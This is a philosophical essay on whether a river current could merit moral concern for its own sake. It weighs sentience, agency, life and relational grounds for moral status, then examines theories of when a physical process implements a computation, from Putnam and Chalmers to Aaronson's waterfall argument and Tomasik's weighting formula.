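# Could a river current matter morally? Simple computations and the criteria for moral concern

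## What makes something matter for its own sake

Whether a river current could matter morally for its own sake, and not only because people and animals depend on it, is a question in ethics and the philosophy of mind. Most people would say no without much thought, but a few writers think it might matter a little. They argue that moving water carries out computations, as minds do, and so deserves a small share of the concern we give to minds. To judge this argument, we need to know what the current does and what makes anything matter for its own sake.

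What the current does is simple enough to put in one line of algebra. Gravity pulls the water along the slope of the bed, friction with the bed and banks holds it back, and in steady flow the two balance. The drag on each square metre of bed is then roughly

τ = ρghS

where ρ is the density of the water, g the acceleration due to gravity, h the depth and S the slope. For a river two metres deep that drops one metre in every kilometre, this comes to about 20 newtons per square metre, the weight of two litres of water. That is enough to start pebbles two or three centimetres across rolling along the bottom. Sand lifts, the outer bank of a bend caves in, gravel settles where the flow slackens, and the new shape of the bed steers the water that arrives next. A flood wave flattens and lengthens on its way downstream, because the channel stores water as the level rises and lets it go as the level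 falls. Nobody needs to mention a mind to explain any of this, or a calculation either.

### The terms

Philosophers call something a moral patient if how it is treated matters for its own sake, and a moral agent if it can have duties. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a hurricane: it can be bad when a storm kills someone, but only a rational agent who kills knowingly also does wrong. The same is true of a river in flood, since no one thinks the current has duties. But this doesn't determine whether we could owe the current anything, because a newborn has no duties either and we owe the newborn a great deal.

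Polluting a river can be wrong even if we owe the river nothing. Suppose a factory empties solvent into a river, killing the fish and ruining a downstream town's drinking water. The factory's owners have wronged the townspeople and, on most views, the fish. Objecting to the pollution for their sake is indirect concern for the river. Direct concern would mean counting the effect on the current itself against the act, apart from any effect on people or fish. The claim about computation is about direct concern, so evidence about drinking water doesn't support it.

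A physical process is a series of changes in matter, such as water flowing or a nerve cell firing. An algorithm, such as long division, is an abstract procedure made up of states and rules. A child can carry out long division with a pencil, and a calculator can do it with transistors. A physical process implements an algorithm when it carries the algorithm out, though philosophers disagree over what that takes.

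Functionalists hold that what a mental state does in a system, rather than what the system is made of, determines which state it is. On this view, pain is whatever state arises from damage, seizes attention and drives the creature to protect itself. Computational functionalism is the narrower hypothesis that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Long and colleagues think it is neither clearly correct nor clearly incorrect. Panpsychists hold that all physical things, including water, have mind or experience to some degree. A functionalist might extend moral concern to a river current because of what it does, while a panpsychist might do so because it is a physical thing. Evidence for functionalism is not evidence for panpsychism.

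Philosophers have proposed four main grounds for being a moral patient: sentience, agency, life, and standing in certain relations to others. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from philosophers at Oxford, covers the dispute between sentience, consciousness and agency, and notes that each of these views can recognise the moral standing of humans. A healthy adult human feels, wants, lives and belongs to a family, so we can't use the cases we are surest about to determine which of these gives someone moral standing. For that we can use unusual cases, such as a river.

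### Sentience

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In the classic statement of its importance, Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer later called sentience the only defensible boundary of concern for others.

Pain is directly bad for the creature that feels it, whatever else is true of that creature. If a thing can't feel anything, it is hard to see how a blow, a dam or a dose of poison could be bad for it. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, a Harvard lecture on ethics and the biology of experience, Godfrey-Smith (2023) calls the strong version of this view the Sentience Principle: "All and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration." Few people dispute that all sentient beings have such interests, so most objections are to the claim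 that only sentient beings do, which is the part that excludes rivers.

One objection comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines "Vulcans" that are conscious and about as complex as people but feel no pleasure or pain. Chalmers thinks it would be wrong to kill one. If so, some kinds of mind matter without sentience in the strict sense, and we should speak of consciousness instead. Godfrey-Smith doubts that a creature without pleasure or pain could behave so much like a human, though he takes the possibility of consciousness without them more seriously for animals with simpler nervous systems. A Vulcan also has plans and preferences, so it is hard to know whether our intuitions respond to its consciousness or its agency. Either way, the example does little to support moral concern for a river current, because a Vulcan is as complex as a person.

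To judge whether the current feels anything good or bad, it helps to look at the evidence that persuades people about insects and snails, which are only slightly less strange cases. Godfrey-Smith reports a 2022 experiment by Matilda Gibbons and colleagues in which bumblebees could feed from heated or unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heated feeders, but less so when those held sweeter sugar water, and they relied on memory to trade heat against sweetness. He also describes snails and fly larvae that become jumpy in general after an electric shock, well beyond the part of the body that was shocked. Neither finding is decisive, but they carry weight because a bad event affects the animal's behavior broadly and competes with other things the animal seeks.

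A rockfall affects a current's flow for years and over kilometres too, so a lasting and widespread effect proves little by itself. The bees also weigh heat against sugar, and nothing in the water corresponds to that. The current has no state in which things go badly for it and which it then acts to leave, so it doesn't meet the ordinary tests for sentience. A panpsychist may reply that there is experience in the water anyway, but to argue that the current is sentient, they would also have to claim that the experience feels good or bad and say whether it belongs to the molecule, the eddy or the whole river.

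The boundary of sentience may not be sharp, so a river current might fall short of it less absolutely than a yes-or-no test suggests. Godfrey-Smith thinks sentience probably comes in degrees, strong in some animals and faint but real in others, rather than being either on or off as people often picture it. He compares it to life, where borderline cases seemed less mysterious once biologists had a finer set of concepts. On what he calls partial gradualism, there is still a yes-or-no answer to whether a creature has any sentience, and only those that have some differ in degree. On complete gradualism, even the question of whether a creature has any sentience lacks a sharp answer.

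The ethical principle would then have to change as well. After the lecture, the philosopher Selim Berker pointed out to Godfrey-Smith that "worthy" is already a matter of degree, so the principle can become the claim that beings that are more clearly sentient have interests more worthy of consideration. Godfrey-Smith accepts this. He also thinks that "sentience" may turn out, under closer study, to be several properties, and that different properties might call for different kinds of consideration.

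The idea that sentience comes in degrees offers the most promising argument that a river matters a tiny bit, but the argument is weaker than it looks, because a quantity that comes in degrees can still be zero. Wealth comes in degrees, for example, and a stone has none. Godfrey-Smith puts plants in the "no" category for sentience, at least so far, rather than in the grey area, because he thinks nervous systems are part of what explains felt experience. Someone who accepts everything he says about gradation still needs a separate reason to think that moving water has any sentience at all.

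He also distinguishes discovering the limits of sentience from deciding the boundaries of moral consideration, which the light-switch picture treats as one task. We make that decision more or less reasonably, under pressure to treat like cases alike. He rejects the idea that moral status is an independent property that our intuitions detect. If he is right, even a complete science of experience would not settle whether rivers matter morally. We would know which cases are alike, but we would still have to decide which similarities count.

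### Agency and interests without consciousness

The main alternative to sentience as the basis for moral concern is desire. If someone wants something, their life seems to go better when they get it and worse when they do not, and this can be true even if they never find out. Many people think we can wrong the dead by breaking promises to them, even though the dead feel nothing. On this view, a being with desires has interests and is therefore a moral patient, whether or not it is conscious.

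Long and colleagues distinguish three levels of what they call robust agency. An intentional agent has states that represent what is the case, what ought to be the case and what to do, and these states work together to turn perception into action. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject its own beliefs and desires. A rational agent can also ask whether those beliefs and desires are justified and adopt principles. Long and colleagues claim only that there is a realistic possibility that agency of this kind is enough to make something a moral patient.

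Godfrey-Smith provides some of the best material for this position, though he does not hold it. He argues that agency extends further in nature than sentience does. His example is the evening primrose. In a 2019 study, researchers played the sound of a flying bee to the flowers, and within three minutes the flowers were producing sweeter nectar. The flowers vibrated in response to pollinator sounds but not to higher-pitched ones. Godfrey-Smith says the primrose has a good of its own, not one invented by an observer, and pursues it by tracking what is going on around it.

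Godfrey-Smith uses the primrose to challenge two philosophers, Christine Korsgaard and Martha Nussbaum, whose theories of what we owe to animals start from choosing and striving but include only sentient creatures. If striving is the basis of the theory, he sees no clear reason to require sentience as well, since the plant also strives. Nussbaum contrasts felt attraction with merely mechanical movement, and Godfrey-Smith thinks this leaves out the many organisms in between, which direct themselves at things in the world without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything.

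Even so, he ends up close to them. He concludes that agency matters a great deal among complex sentient beings, and not only because of how it feels, but that it does not matter without sentience. He admits that this is untidy. His defence is that theories of respect for agents developed around human social life, and the primrose is so remote from that life that extending them to it is possible but poorly motivated. That seems a fair description of where most people's concern stops. It does not refute someone who wants to include the primrose, and he does not claim that it does.

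The usual objection to basing moral concern on agency is that too many things count as agents. A thermostat senses the room's temperature and responds to it, and Long and colleagues note that the broadest definition of an agent covers thermostats. They use a more demanding definition instead. But each more demanding definition reopens the dispute over consciousness, since some philosophers think that genuine beliefs and desires require feeling.

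On the demanding definition, a current is not an agent because it has no state that represents how things ought to be. Water moves where the forces on it push and stops when they balance, so it will sit in a hollow indefinitely even if there is a lower course a metre beyond the lip. No state of the water represents the sea or corrects the flow when it heads elsewhere, so water "seeks the sea" only in a figurative sense.

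On a weaker test, the current does surprisingly well. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems into three classes by how they transform what comes in. In Class I the output simply follows the input, up to a scaling factor and some noise, with no memory. In Class II the system applies a fixed transformation that can depend on past inputs. In Class III the transformation itself changes as a result of what the system did before:

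Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Here I is the input, R the response, ε random error, T the rule that turns input into response, and G the rule by which T updates itself. They propose that only Class III systems meet a necessary condition for agency. They put a simple on/off thermostat in Class I. Their Class II example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. Their Class III example is a memristor with slow feedback that adjusts the memristor's sensitivity.

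A stretch of river can be treated as a system whose input is the water arriving at the top and whose output is the water leaving at the bottom. The channel smooths a flood much as an electrical low-pass filter smooths a signal, and such filters are a listed example of Class II. But the flow also cuts the bed, and the new bed changes how the channel handles the next flood. This process has the form of the Class III equations, so by this classification an eroding river meets a criterion that a thermostat does not.

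That a river can meet this criterion is better taken as a sign that the criterion is easy to meet than as evidence that rivers have the beginnings of agency. Kagan and colleagues present it as necessary but not sufficient, and they state that describing two systems in the same terms does not make them morally equal. Whether a river meets the criterion also depends on whether we count the bed, which holds the memory, as part of the system or as its surroundings. The water alone loses its record of the last flood as soon as the floodwater has passed.

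### Personhood without feeling

One recent argument for moral status without sentience is about persons rather than simple agents. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) take their account of a person from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls counted someone as a full and equal member of society, for purposes of justice, if they have two "moral powers": the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them, and the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of their own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so an artificial system with no inner life could in principle be a person.

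They reach this conclusion by asking what each power is for. Rawls wanted citizens who act from principles of justice, not just comply when it suits them. A merely compliant citizen may defect when the balance of power shifts. He is ruled out because he is unreliable, not because he lacks a feeling, and a system without feelings could be reliable across the full range of circumstances. They treat the second power similarly. Rawls let citizens hold conceptions of the good that make no mention of how anything feels. An artist, for example, may care about her work and be indifferent to her own happiness. Rawls also denied that the intensity of a citizen's desires gives her claims on society more weight.

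A natural objection is that nothing can go well or badly for a thing that feels nothing, so it makes no more sense to speak of its "own good" than of a spreadsheet's. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this assumes a contested theory of welfare. Other theories count achievement, knowledge or the satisfaction of desire as good for someone, even without feeling. Rawls designed his conception so that citizens with deep disagreements could share it, so it cannot require them to accept one side's theory of welfare. A subtler critic may say that something is not really good for an agent if it leaves that agent unmoved. They answer that this complaint was always meant to stop philosophers from overruling people about their own lives, and that it makes little sense to use it against an agent that can state and revise its own aims.

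Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also argue from proportion. If personhood required sentience, a system with both moral powers but no sentience would have the standing of a chair, and giving it about as much feeling as a shrimp has would make it a full citizen. They find that absurd. The example proves less than they want, because Rawls set a minimum level for the moral powers too, and a system just below it would make the same leap with a very slight improvement in its grasp of justice. Under any threshold, a small change in the last requirement to be met produces a large change in status. Their stronger point is about fairness. If such systems had helped to produce a society's wealth and kept its rules, it would be hard to justify giving them nothing because of a claim about their inner states that no one can check.

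They do not think any current AI system has the two powers, or that later systems will develop them unprompted. They tentatively favour treating any system that did have both powers as a person, while rethinking what persons so different from one another would owe each other.

This account drops the sentience requirement but sets a standard that is harder for simple things to meet. A river current cannot grasp a principle or revise a plan. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also require that a person's commitments last over time, which leads them to doubt that a "momentary" person is possible. Their argument still leaves room for moral patients who are not persons. Rawls did not mean his conception to explain what we owe to animals, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar grant that animals have interests we should weigh. So the current's failure to be a person rules out only this basis for moral concern.

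### Life, and a good of one's own

Perhaps something can matter for its own sake without being able to feel or choose. Kenneth Goodpaster argued in "On Being Morally Considerable" (1978) that being alive is the only non-arbitrary criterion for moral consideration. On his account, sentience evolved because it helps organisms detect and avoid threats to their lives, so it would be strange if sentience had moral importance but the life it helps preserve had none. Goodpaster also distinguished whether something deserves consideration from how much it deserves, so a tree could deserve some consideration but less than a child.

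Paul Taylor developed the position in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He wrote that each organism is a teleological centre of life, meaning that its growth, repair and reproduction all tend towards keeping it going, and so some things are good for it whether or not it knows or cares. For example, we can say that a gardener harms a tree by compacting the soil around its roots without supposing that the tree minds. Taylor did not extend this view to inanimate objects.

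In *Practical Ethics*, Singer replies that talk of plants pursuing their good is metaphorical, and that we might as well say a river pursues its own good by striving to reach the sea, or that a guided missile's good is to blow itself up. To meet this challenge, Goodpaster and Taylor must say what a plant has that a river lacks, without assuming that the plant has a mind.

Plants at least partly meet the requirement that things can go well or badly for them. When a branch breaks, a tree seals the wound, because earlier trees that sealed wounds left descendants. The tree's parts work to maintain a certain condition, and we can find out what damages it. A current has no such condition. The closest case is an eddy behind a boulder, which keeps its shape for months while different water passes through it. But the boulder and the slope keep the eddy there. If the boulder is removed, the eddy disappears,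 and nothing in the water works to prevent that. A current has no healthy level of flow, and a drought does not injure it.

When people call a river healthy, they say something true about its fish, insects and plants, and the conditions that let them live. Environmental ethicists disagree about whether a whole ecosystem could have a good of its own, beyond that of its members, and Godfrey-Smith leaves the question open when he endorses the "only" half of his principle. But an ecosystem is much more than moving water. The missile in Singer's challenge is a harder case than the river, because it does correct its course towards a target, and those who ground moral concern in life have to explain why that is not enough. Taylor's answer was that a machine's goals are its makers'. Whether or not that answer works, it gives no reason for moral concern about a current, which has neither a maker's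 goals nor its own.

### Relations and legal standing

One river's legal status seems to suggest that a river can matter for its own sake. Section 14 of New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* (2017), which received assent on 20 March 2017, is headed "Te Awa Tupua declared to be legal person". Te Awa Tupua is the Māori name for the Whanganui River, on the country's North Island, as one whole. Chris Finlayson, then Attorney-General, explained in *New Zealand river recognised as 'legal person'* (2017) that the river would have the rights, duties and liabilities of a legal person. According to Kelly (2020), it was the first river anywhere to become one.

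The reasons were historical. The explanatory note to New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* traces the measure to a deed that the Crown and Whanganui iwi (the Māori people of the river) signed on 5 August 2014. The deed settled Treaty of Waitangi claims about how the Crown had gained control of the river. The grievances included the removal of minerals and traditional structures and the diversion of the headwaters for hydroelectric power. Whanganui District Council's *Te Awa Tupua* gives the purpose as recognizing the special relationship between the river and the iwi, and protecting and restoring the river for the long term.

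Gerrard Albert, a spokesman for Whanganui iwi, on whose behalf the claim was made, put it more strongly. He told the Whanganui Chronicle that their existence as a people is bound up with the river, and quoted the saying "I am the river and the river is me." He said they have always seen the river as a single living being from the mountains to the sea, including its bed, waters, fisheries, plants and animals. Kelly notes that the Act defines the iwi in part through ancestors who exercised customary rights and responsibilities relating to the river.

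This is a relational ground for moral status, and it has philosophical defenders outside Māori thought. They are right that many ordinary obligations don't depend on first assessing someone's mental capacities. People feel bound to their mothers, for example, without first checking that they are sentient. On this view, we should start from the relationships we already have rather than search for a single property that confers moral status.

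The usual worry about basing moral concern on relationships is that it leaves out those who have none. An abandoned child whom nobody loves has as strong a claim as any other child, so relationships cannot be the only basis for moral concern. They may still add duties to those that sentience or life creates. That would fit the Whanganui River well, since its people have obligations to it that a visitor from Norway may lack, though the visitor has good reason to respect those obligations.

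The Whanganui meets this criterion for those who stand in the relation. A nameless current in a drainage ditch does not, even if its water moves in the same way. Legal personality is an even looser criterion. Community Law's *Legal personality for maunga, awa and other natural features of the land* compares it to the status of a registered company, whose legal identity is separate from that of its shareholders. Companies own property, sue and are liable for debts, but hardly anyone thinks that a company matters for its own sake. Legislators cannot make something a moral patient by granting it legal personality, though they may be acting on a sincere belief that it already is one, as Whanganui iwi hold of the river.

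None of these reasons depends on what the river computes. If engineers reproduced one stretch of the Whanganui exactly, eddy for eddy, in an indoor channel, the water there would compute whatever the river's current computes, if it computes anything. But the channel would not be a legal person, no people would trace their ancestry along it, and no eels would live in it. Conversely, if someone moved a few hundred boulders with the consent of the iwi, the real river might flow in quite different patterns while the eels did as well as before. Any computation the old patterns performed would stop, but Te Awa Tupua would still be the same legal person, and the river would be worth as much to the life in it. The law and the ecology are therefore not evidence for or against the claim that a current matters because of what it computes.

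## When a river current counts as computing

A river current can deserve moral concern for its computing only if the water itself carries out an algorithm, whether or not anyone measures it. Hydrologists who use water levels to calculate when a flood will arrive are doing the computing themselves. We therefore need a rule for telling when a physical process implements an algorithm, and the most obvious rule counts far too many processes as doing so.

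### The simple mapping account

The obvious rule is that a process implements an algorithm when the changes in the process mirror the steps of the algorithm. Philosophers call this the simple mapping account, a name they owe to Godfrey-Smith. Put exactly, a physical system P implements an automaton M over some period if there is a mapping f from the physical states of P to the states of M such that

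whenever P passes from state p to state q in that period, the rules of M lead from f(p) to f(q).

An automaton here is a set of states with rules for which state follows which. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) uses a small one from Alan Turing. A wheel makes a third of a turn every second, moving through three positions, from q₁ to q₂ to q₃ and back to q₁. A lever can hold the wheel in place, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in one particular position.

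Suppose a river gauge reads 2.41 m at noon, 2.37 m at one o'clock and 2.44 m at two. Let f(2.41) = q₁, f(2.37) = q₂ and f(2.44) = q₃. Under this mapping, the river went from q₁ to q₂ in the first hour and from q₂ to q₃ in the second. Both transitions follow the wheel's rule with the brake off, so by the definition, the river implemented Turing's wheel for those two hours.

We could just as well have matched the river to a wheel that turns backwards, by swapping the labels on the first and last readings. Three readings can be paired with three states in six ways, and each pairing makes the river implement an automaton that visits the states in the order the pairing gives.

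Even so, Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that the account is clear and makes computing objective, because whether a suitable mapping exists doesn't depend on what anyone believes or wants. This matters to anyone who hopes to explain minds by the computations that brains perform. If computing depended on someone interpreting it, the explanation would already presuppose a mind.

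### A pail, a wall and a theorem

The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss devised the first well-known problem case, which William Lycan reported in 1981. In it, a pail of spring water stands in the sun. Warm water rises and cool water sinks, bacteria breed, and enormous numbers of molecules collide. With so much going on, the water might by chance briefly run the same program as a human brain. If running that program is enough for having a mind, the pail has a mind for as long as the coincidence lasts.

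John Searle went further, claiming that the molecules in the wall behind his desk move in so many ways that some pattern among them has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time. Sprevak puts the number of atoms in a typical wall at more than 10²⁵. But Searle did not produce the pattern, and Sprevak notes that we could reasonably ask him to.

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system realizes every abstract finite automaton. A system is open if its surroundings act on it, as they do on nearly everything. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the proof using a rock as the example, but the same argument applies to a stretch of river.

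The proof starts from what Putnam calls a maximal state, which is the complete physical condition of the river at an instant. He argues that an ordinary system is never in the same maximal state twice, because light and gravity from some natural clock in its surroundings keep altering it. Next we choose a period, say 12:00 to 12:07, and divide it into seven one-minute stages. Let s₁ be the set of maximal states the river passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. No state recurs, so these sets don't overlap.

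Then we choose an automaton. Putnam chooses one that alternates between two states, A and B, and so has to run ABABABA. We define two physical states of the river:

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

If we map a to A and b to B, the river goes through the automaton's sequence in those seven minutes. For any other automaton that takes no input, we write out the sequence it would follow and group the river's stages to match.

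The proof requires that states never recur. Gauge readings do recur, and if the river returned to 2.41 m in the evening and then rose straight to 2.44 m, our mapping would fail, because q₁ isn't allowed to lead to q₃. This can't happen with complete physical states, because they never recur.

Science uses many classes whose members differ physically, so lumping together the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes is less of a cheat than it looks. Sprevak mentions thermal energy, which is the same for countless different arrangements of molecules, and the electrical states of a computer, where signals in quite different components can count as the same state. Chalmers also declines to attack Putnam on this point, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out such groupings.

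### If the reading had been different

Suppose the river had stood at 2.38 m at one o'clock instead of 2.37 m. Our mapping has no entry for 2.38. We can add one and map it to q₂, but only because we already know that we need q₂. We also have no reason to expect that the river would still have reached 2.44 m an hour later. It might have gone to 2.40 m, and then we would have mapped 2.40 to q₃.

If someone had pulled the brake lever at noon, Turing's wheel would have stayed at q₁. Nothing in the river corresponds to the lever, so we can't say what the river would have done if someone had pulled it.

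Chalmers bases his objection to Putnam on cases like these. He argues that a system implements an automaton only if being in one state would reliably lead it into the next, however it got there. It isn't enough that one state happened to follow the other. Putnam's river fails this requirement because it is open to its surroundings. A gust of wind or a floating branch at 12:03 would have sent the water into states that belong to neither a nor b.

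Putnam's mapping also fails the counterfactual condition, which requires that a system would have followed the automaton's rules for states it didn't reach and inputs it didn't receive. Most automata have such rules, but Putnam matched only a trace, the computer science term for the list of states from one run. A written record of a chess game is a trace, for example, and it can't respond to a different move.

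Chalmers found that he could repair Putnam's proof against this objection, which many philosophers had for a while taken as a complete answer. Suppose a system contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, a part that stays at whichever of its many settings it starts in. A watch lodged among the stones would serve as the clock, and a scratch on one of the stones, which could have been in many different places, would serve as the dial. We can write [i, j] for the state in which the watch is at tick i and the dial is at setting j.

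With the dial at 1, the system goes through [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on, and we map these to the automaton's run from its starting state. If that run misses some of the automaton's states, we pick one of them and map [1,2], [2,2], [3,2] and so on to the run that begins there. We repeat this with further dial settings until every state has something mapped to it. All the conditionals are now true. If the dial had been at 2, for example, the watch would have taken the system through the second series just as reliably. So a river with a watch in it implements every automaton that takes no input.

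Chalmers concludes that such automata are the wrong tool for describing minds, because each can only go through a fixed series of states. A videotape of someone's life does that too, but it doesn't think. A mind must be able to respond differently when different things happen to it, so its description must include inputs.

Adding inputs blocks the universal result, since a river doesn't have the inputs and outputs of a word processor, but a smaller problem remains. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives with one that tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If we give the first machine a dial and a memory that records its inputs, a Putnam-style mapping makes it implement the prime-tester as well. Two systems could therefore implement all the same computations even if their internal workings had nothing in common.

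His remedy is to require that a computation have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, each overall state is a list [S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ], with rules for how each entry depends on the others a moment before. To implement it, a physical system needs a separate region for each entry, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require, even for combinations of states that never occur. Someone could still fake an implementation, but only with a system in which every part records the previous state of all the parts. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, too large to fit in any river.

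Sprevak doubts that this settles the matter. He argues that some architectures can't be translated faithfully into lists of regions. A Turing machine, for example, keeps the data on its tape separate from the control states of its head, and he thinks the translation loses this distinction. He also argues that the triviality problem returns. Chalmers admits that his definition lets in the impossibly large fakes. He suggests that we might exclude them by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each step, but he leaves the details open. These are real gaps in a general theory of computing, but they give us little reason to think an ordinary river runs the program of a brain. Chalmers requires the parts to be organized in a particular way, and we have not found that organization in a river.

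### Branches that never run

Bishop objects to the counterfactual condition. Experience happens at a time, and he finds it hard to see how a feeling could depend on what would have happened in circumstances that didn't arise.

He imagines a robot, R1, looking at a red square that never changes. Its program copies the fine organization of some conscious system. At each point where the program could branch, one path runs and the others don't. We delete one of the unused paths, and the robot goes through the same states as before and still reports a red square. We repeat this until no branches are left and the program is a fixed sequence. If the counterfactual condition matters to experience, the robot's experience of red must have dimmed or disappeared at some point. But we deleted only paths that were playing no part. Programmers do the same thing when they know a program's input in advance,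 write the values into the code and cut out everything that won't run.

Chalmers told Bishop that the stripped robot has lost its sensitivity to input and is no better than a wind-up toy. Bishop replied with the example of a camera fault that leaves R1's image store stuck on a picture of a red square. R1 is then also insensitive to the scene in front of it, but its program is working on the same data as before. Bishop thinks its experience would continue too, like that of someone hallucinating red.

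The two robots do differ, however. Chalmers pointed out that the brain of a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed would still respond if something stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex. Likewise, the program of the robot with the broken camera would respond if the contents of its image store changed, whereas the stripped program wouldn't. But this doesn't explain why a response that never occurs should make any difference to how red looks now, and on that question Bishop's argument remains largely convincing.

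Bishop's argument has less force when applied to rivers. In the stripped robot, the number in one memory cell still determines the number in another, as the original program specified. Under Putnam's mapping, no part of the river corresponds to any memory cell, and we label its overall states to fit whatever the water did. Deleting unused branches, however many, would not make the robot like the river in this respect. To extend the argument from the robot to the river, Bishop must also assume that only the sequence of overall states matters to experience, and the deletions don't support that assumption.

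Bishop thinks it absurd that all matter should feel, and concludes that functionalism is false, so he did not mean his argument as a defence of conscious rivers. Someone who keeps functionalism and uses his argument to argue that a current is conscious must also accept that the pail and the wall have every experience that any program could produce.

### Waterfalls and chess

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) considers how much computation the mapping itself requires. If someone claims that a waterfall is playing chess, then to get a move from it we would have to translate the position on the board into a state of the water, observe what the water does next, and translate the result back into a move. Aaronson conjectures that the water would not help, because any chess program that uses the waterfall could be replaced by one that doesn't, plays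 equally well, and needs about as much time and memory.

If Aaronson's conjecture about waterfalls is right, all the computation needed to play chess happens in translating the waterfall's motion into moves. A pocket calculator is different because it lets someone multiply two ten-digit numbers much faster, even counting the time spent pressing keys. That difference doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the calculator. The conjecture would be hard to prove, since a proof would have to cover every possible chess program.

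Euan McLean and David Manheim later argued online about what the test adds. McLean thought it repeated Chalmers's point that a waterfall might get through one game but not many, and he objected that facts about games the waterfall never played aren't intrinsic to it. Manheim answered that the test is about how complex a system must be to play chess at all. A single game can't show this, since a kilobyte of instructions can reproduce it. Manheim seems to be right about chess, because playing chess is an ability, and someone who can only repeat a single game doesn't have it. McLean's objection applies better to pain, because pain is an event and a creature might feel it only once.

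Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about the possible suffering of very simple systems, has a more practical reply to Aaronson, which is that water sometimes does help with computation. He points to an experiment that Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka of the University of Sussex published in 2003. They set a transparent tank of water over an overhead projector and used four LEGO motors to make waves in it. A camera recorded the ripples, and a computer passed the picture to a perceptron, one of the simplest classifiers, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold.

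The first task was "exclusive or", in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron can't do this alone. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, it would need

w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ and 0 ≤ θ

The first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, which contradicts the third. But if the ripples contain some feature that appears only when both motors run, the perceptron has a third input, x₁x₂, and can solve the task simply by outputting yes whenever x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is greater than one half. The system did solve the problem with the water in place, though Fernando and Sojakka joked that their 700 extra dimensions were far more than it required.

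The experimenters then tested speech, using recordings of one person saying "zero" and "one" twenty times each. They converted the frequencies in the recordings into motor speeds. The perceptron classified about 99 percent of the training data correctly from the ripples, against 75 percent from the raw input. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a perceptron with many more inputs can fit a small training set more easily even if the inputs aren't especially informative. The result for exclusive or doesn't have this weakness, because no choice of weights would have let the perceptron compute it from the raw input.

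Tomasik is right that water can do a real share of a computation, but what the water did in Sussex was quite general. It mixed its inputs and held on to them for a moment. The Conversation's *Researchers built an analogue computer that uses water waves* explains the principle with a bucket and a year of rainfall records. We throw in a big stone for a day of heavy rain, a small one for a day of light rain and none for a dry day, and the waves from different days interact. The same sloshing would work for rainfall or for spoken words. The experimenters made the Sussex tank a recognizer of "zero" by training a set of weights, which were in the computer.

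The experiment also doesn't refute Aaronson's conjecture about chess, which compares programs with similar resources. A perceptron is so limited that almost any help improves it. An ordinary laptop can compute "exclusive or" in a single operation, so adding a tank, a projector and four motors would only slow it down.

### Counting every mapping a little

Tomasik doesn't think there is a fact about which computation a system is really running. He suggests that we count all the interpretations at once and give the more contrived ones less weight. His formula for the moral value of a physical system p is

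value of p = Σ V(c(p,i)) · w(p,i,c(p,i))

where the sum runs over every interpretation i. Here c(p,i) is the computation that p performs under interpretation i, V is the moral value of that computation, and w is the weight of the interpretation. The weights for any one system add up to 1. As one way of setting them, he proposes

w ∝ 2⁻ᴷ

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns a full description of the physical states into a description of the computation's states. Each extra bit in the mapping halves its weight.

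Suppose a river had only two interpretations, one with a 20-bit mapping and the other with a 60-bit mapping. Both lengths are unrealistically short, but they make the arithmetic easy. Suppose also that the computation under the 60-bit mapping is a million times as valuable as the one under the 20-bit mapping.

| | Short mapping | Long mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Length K | 20 bits | 60 bits |
| 2⁻ᴷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
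| Weight w | 0.9999999999991 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Value V | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| V · w | about 1 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Even with that advantage, the computation under the long mapping adds less than a millionth to the total. It would need to be about a trillion times as valuable to count equally. A length of 60 bits is also very short for a contrived mapping. Labeling each second of an hour of flow with one of eight states, in no particular pattern, takes 3 bits a second, or 10,800 bits in all.

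The simplest computations rank highest because their mappings can be so short. An automaton that goes from one state to another whatever happens needs only a rule like "before noon, state 1; after noon, state 2". Every river implements that automaton with perfect reliability. Finding a program as intricate as a brain's in a river takes a long mapping, because the mapping has to supply the structure the water lacks. A laptop running a complicated program avoids the penalty for long mappings, since one uniform rule about voltages identifies every 0 and 1 in the machine. So the formula penalizes contrived mappings, and it penalizes complicated computations only when the physical system supplies little of their structure.

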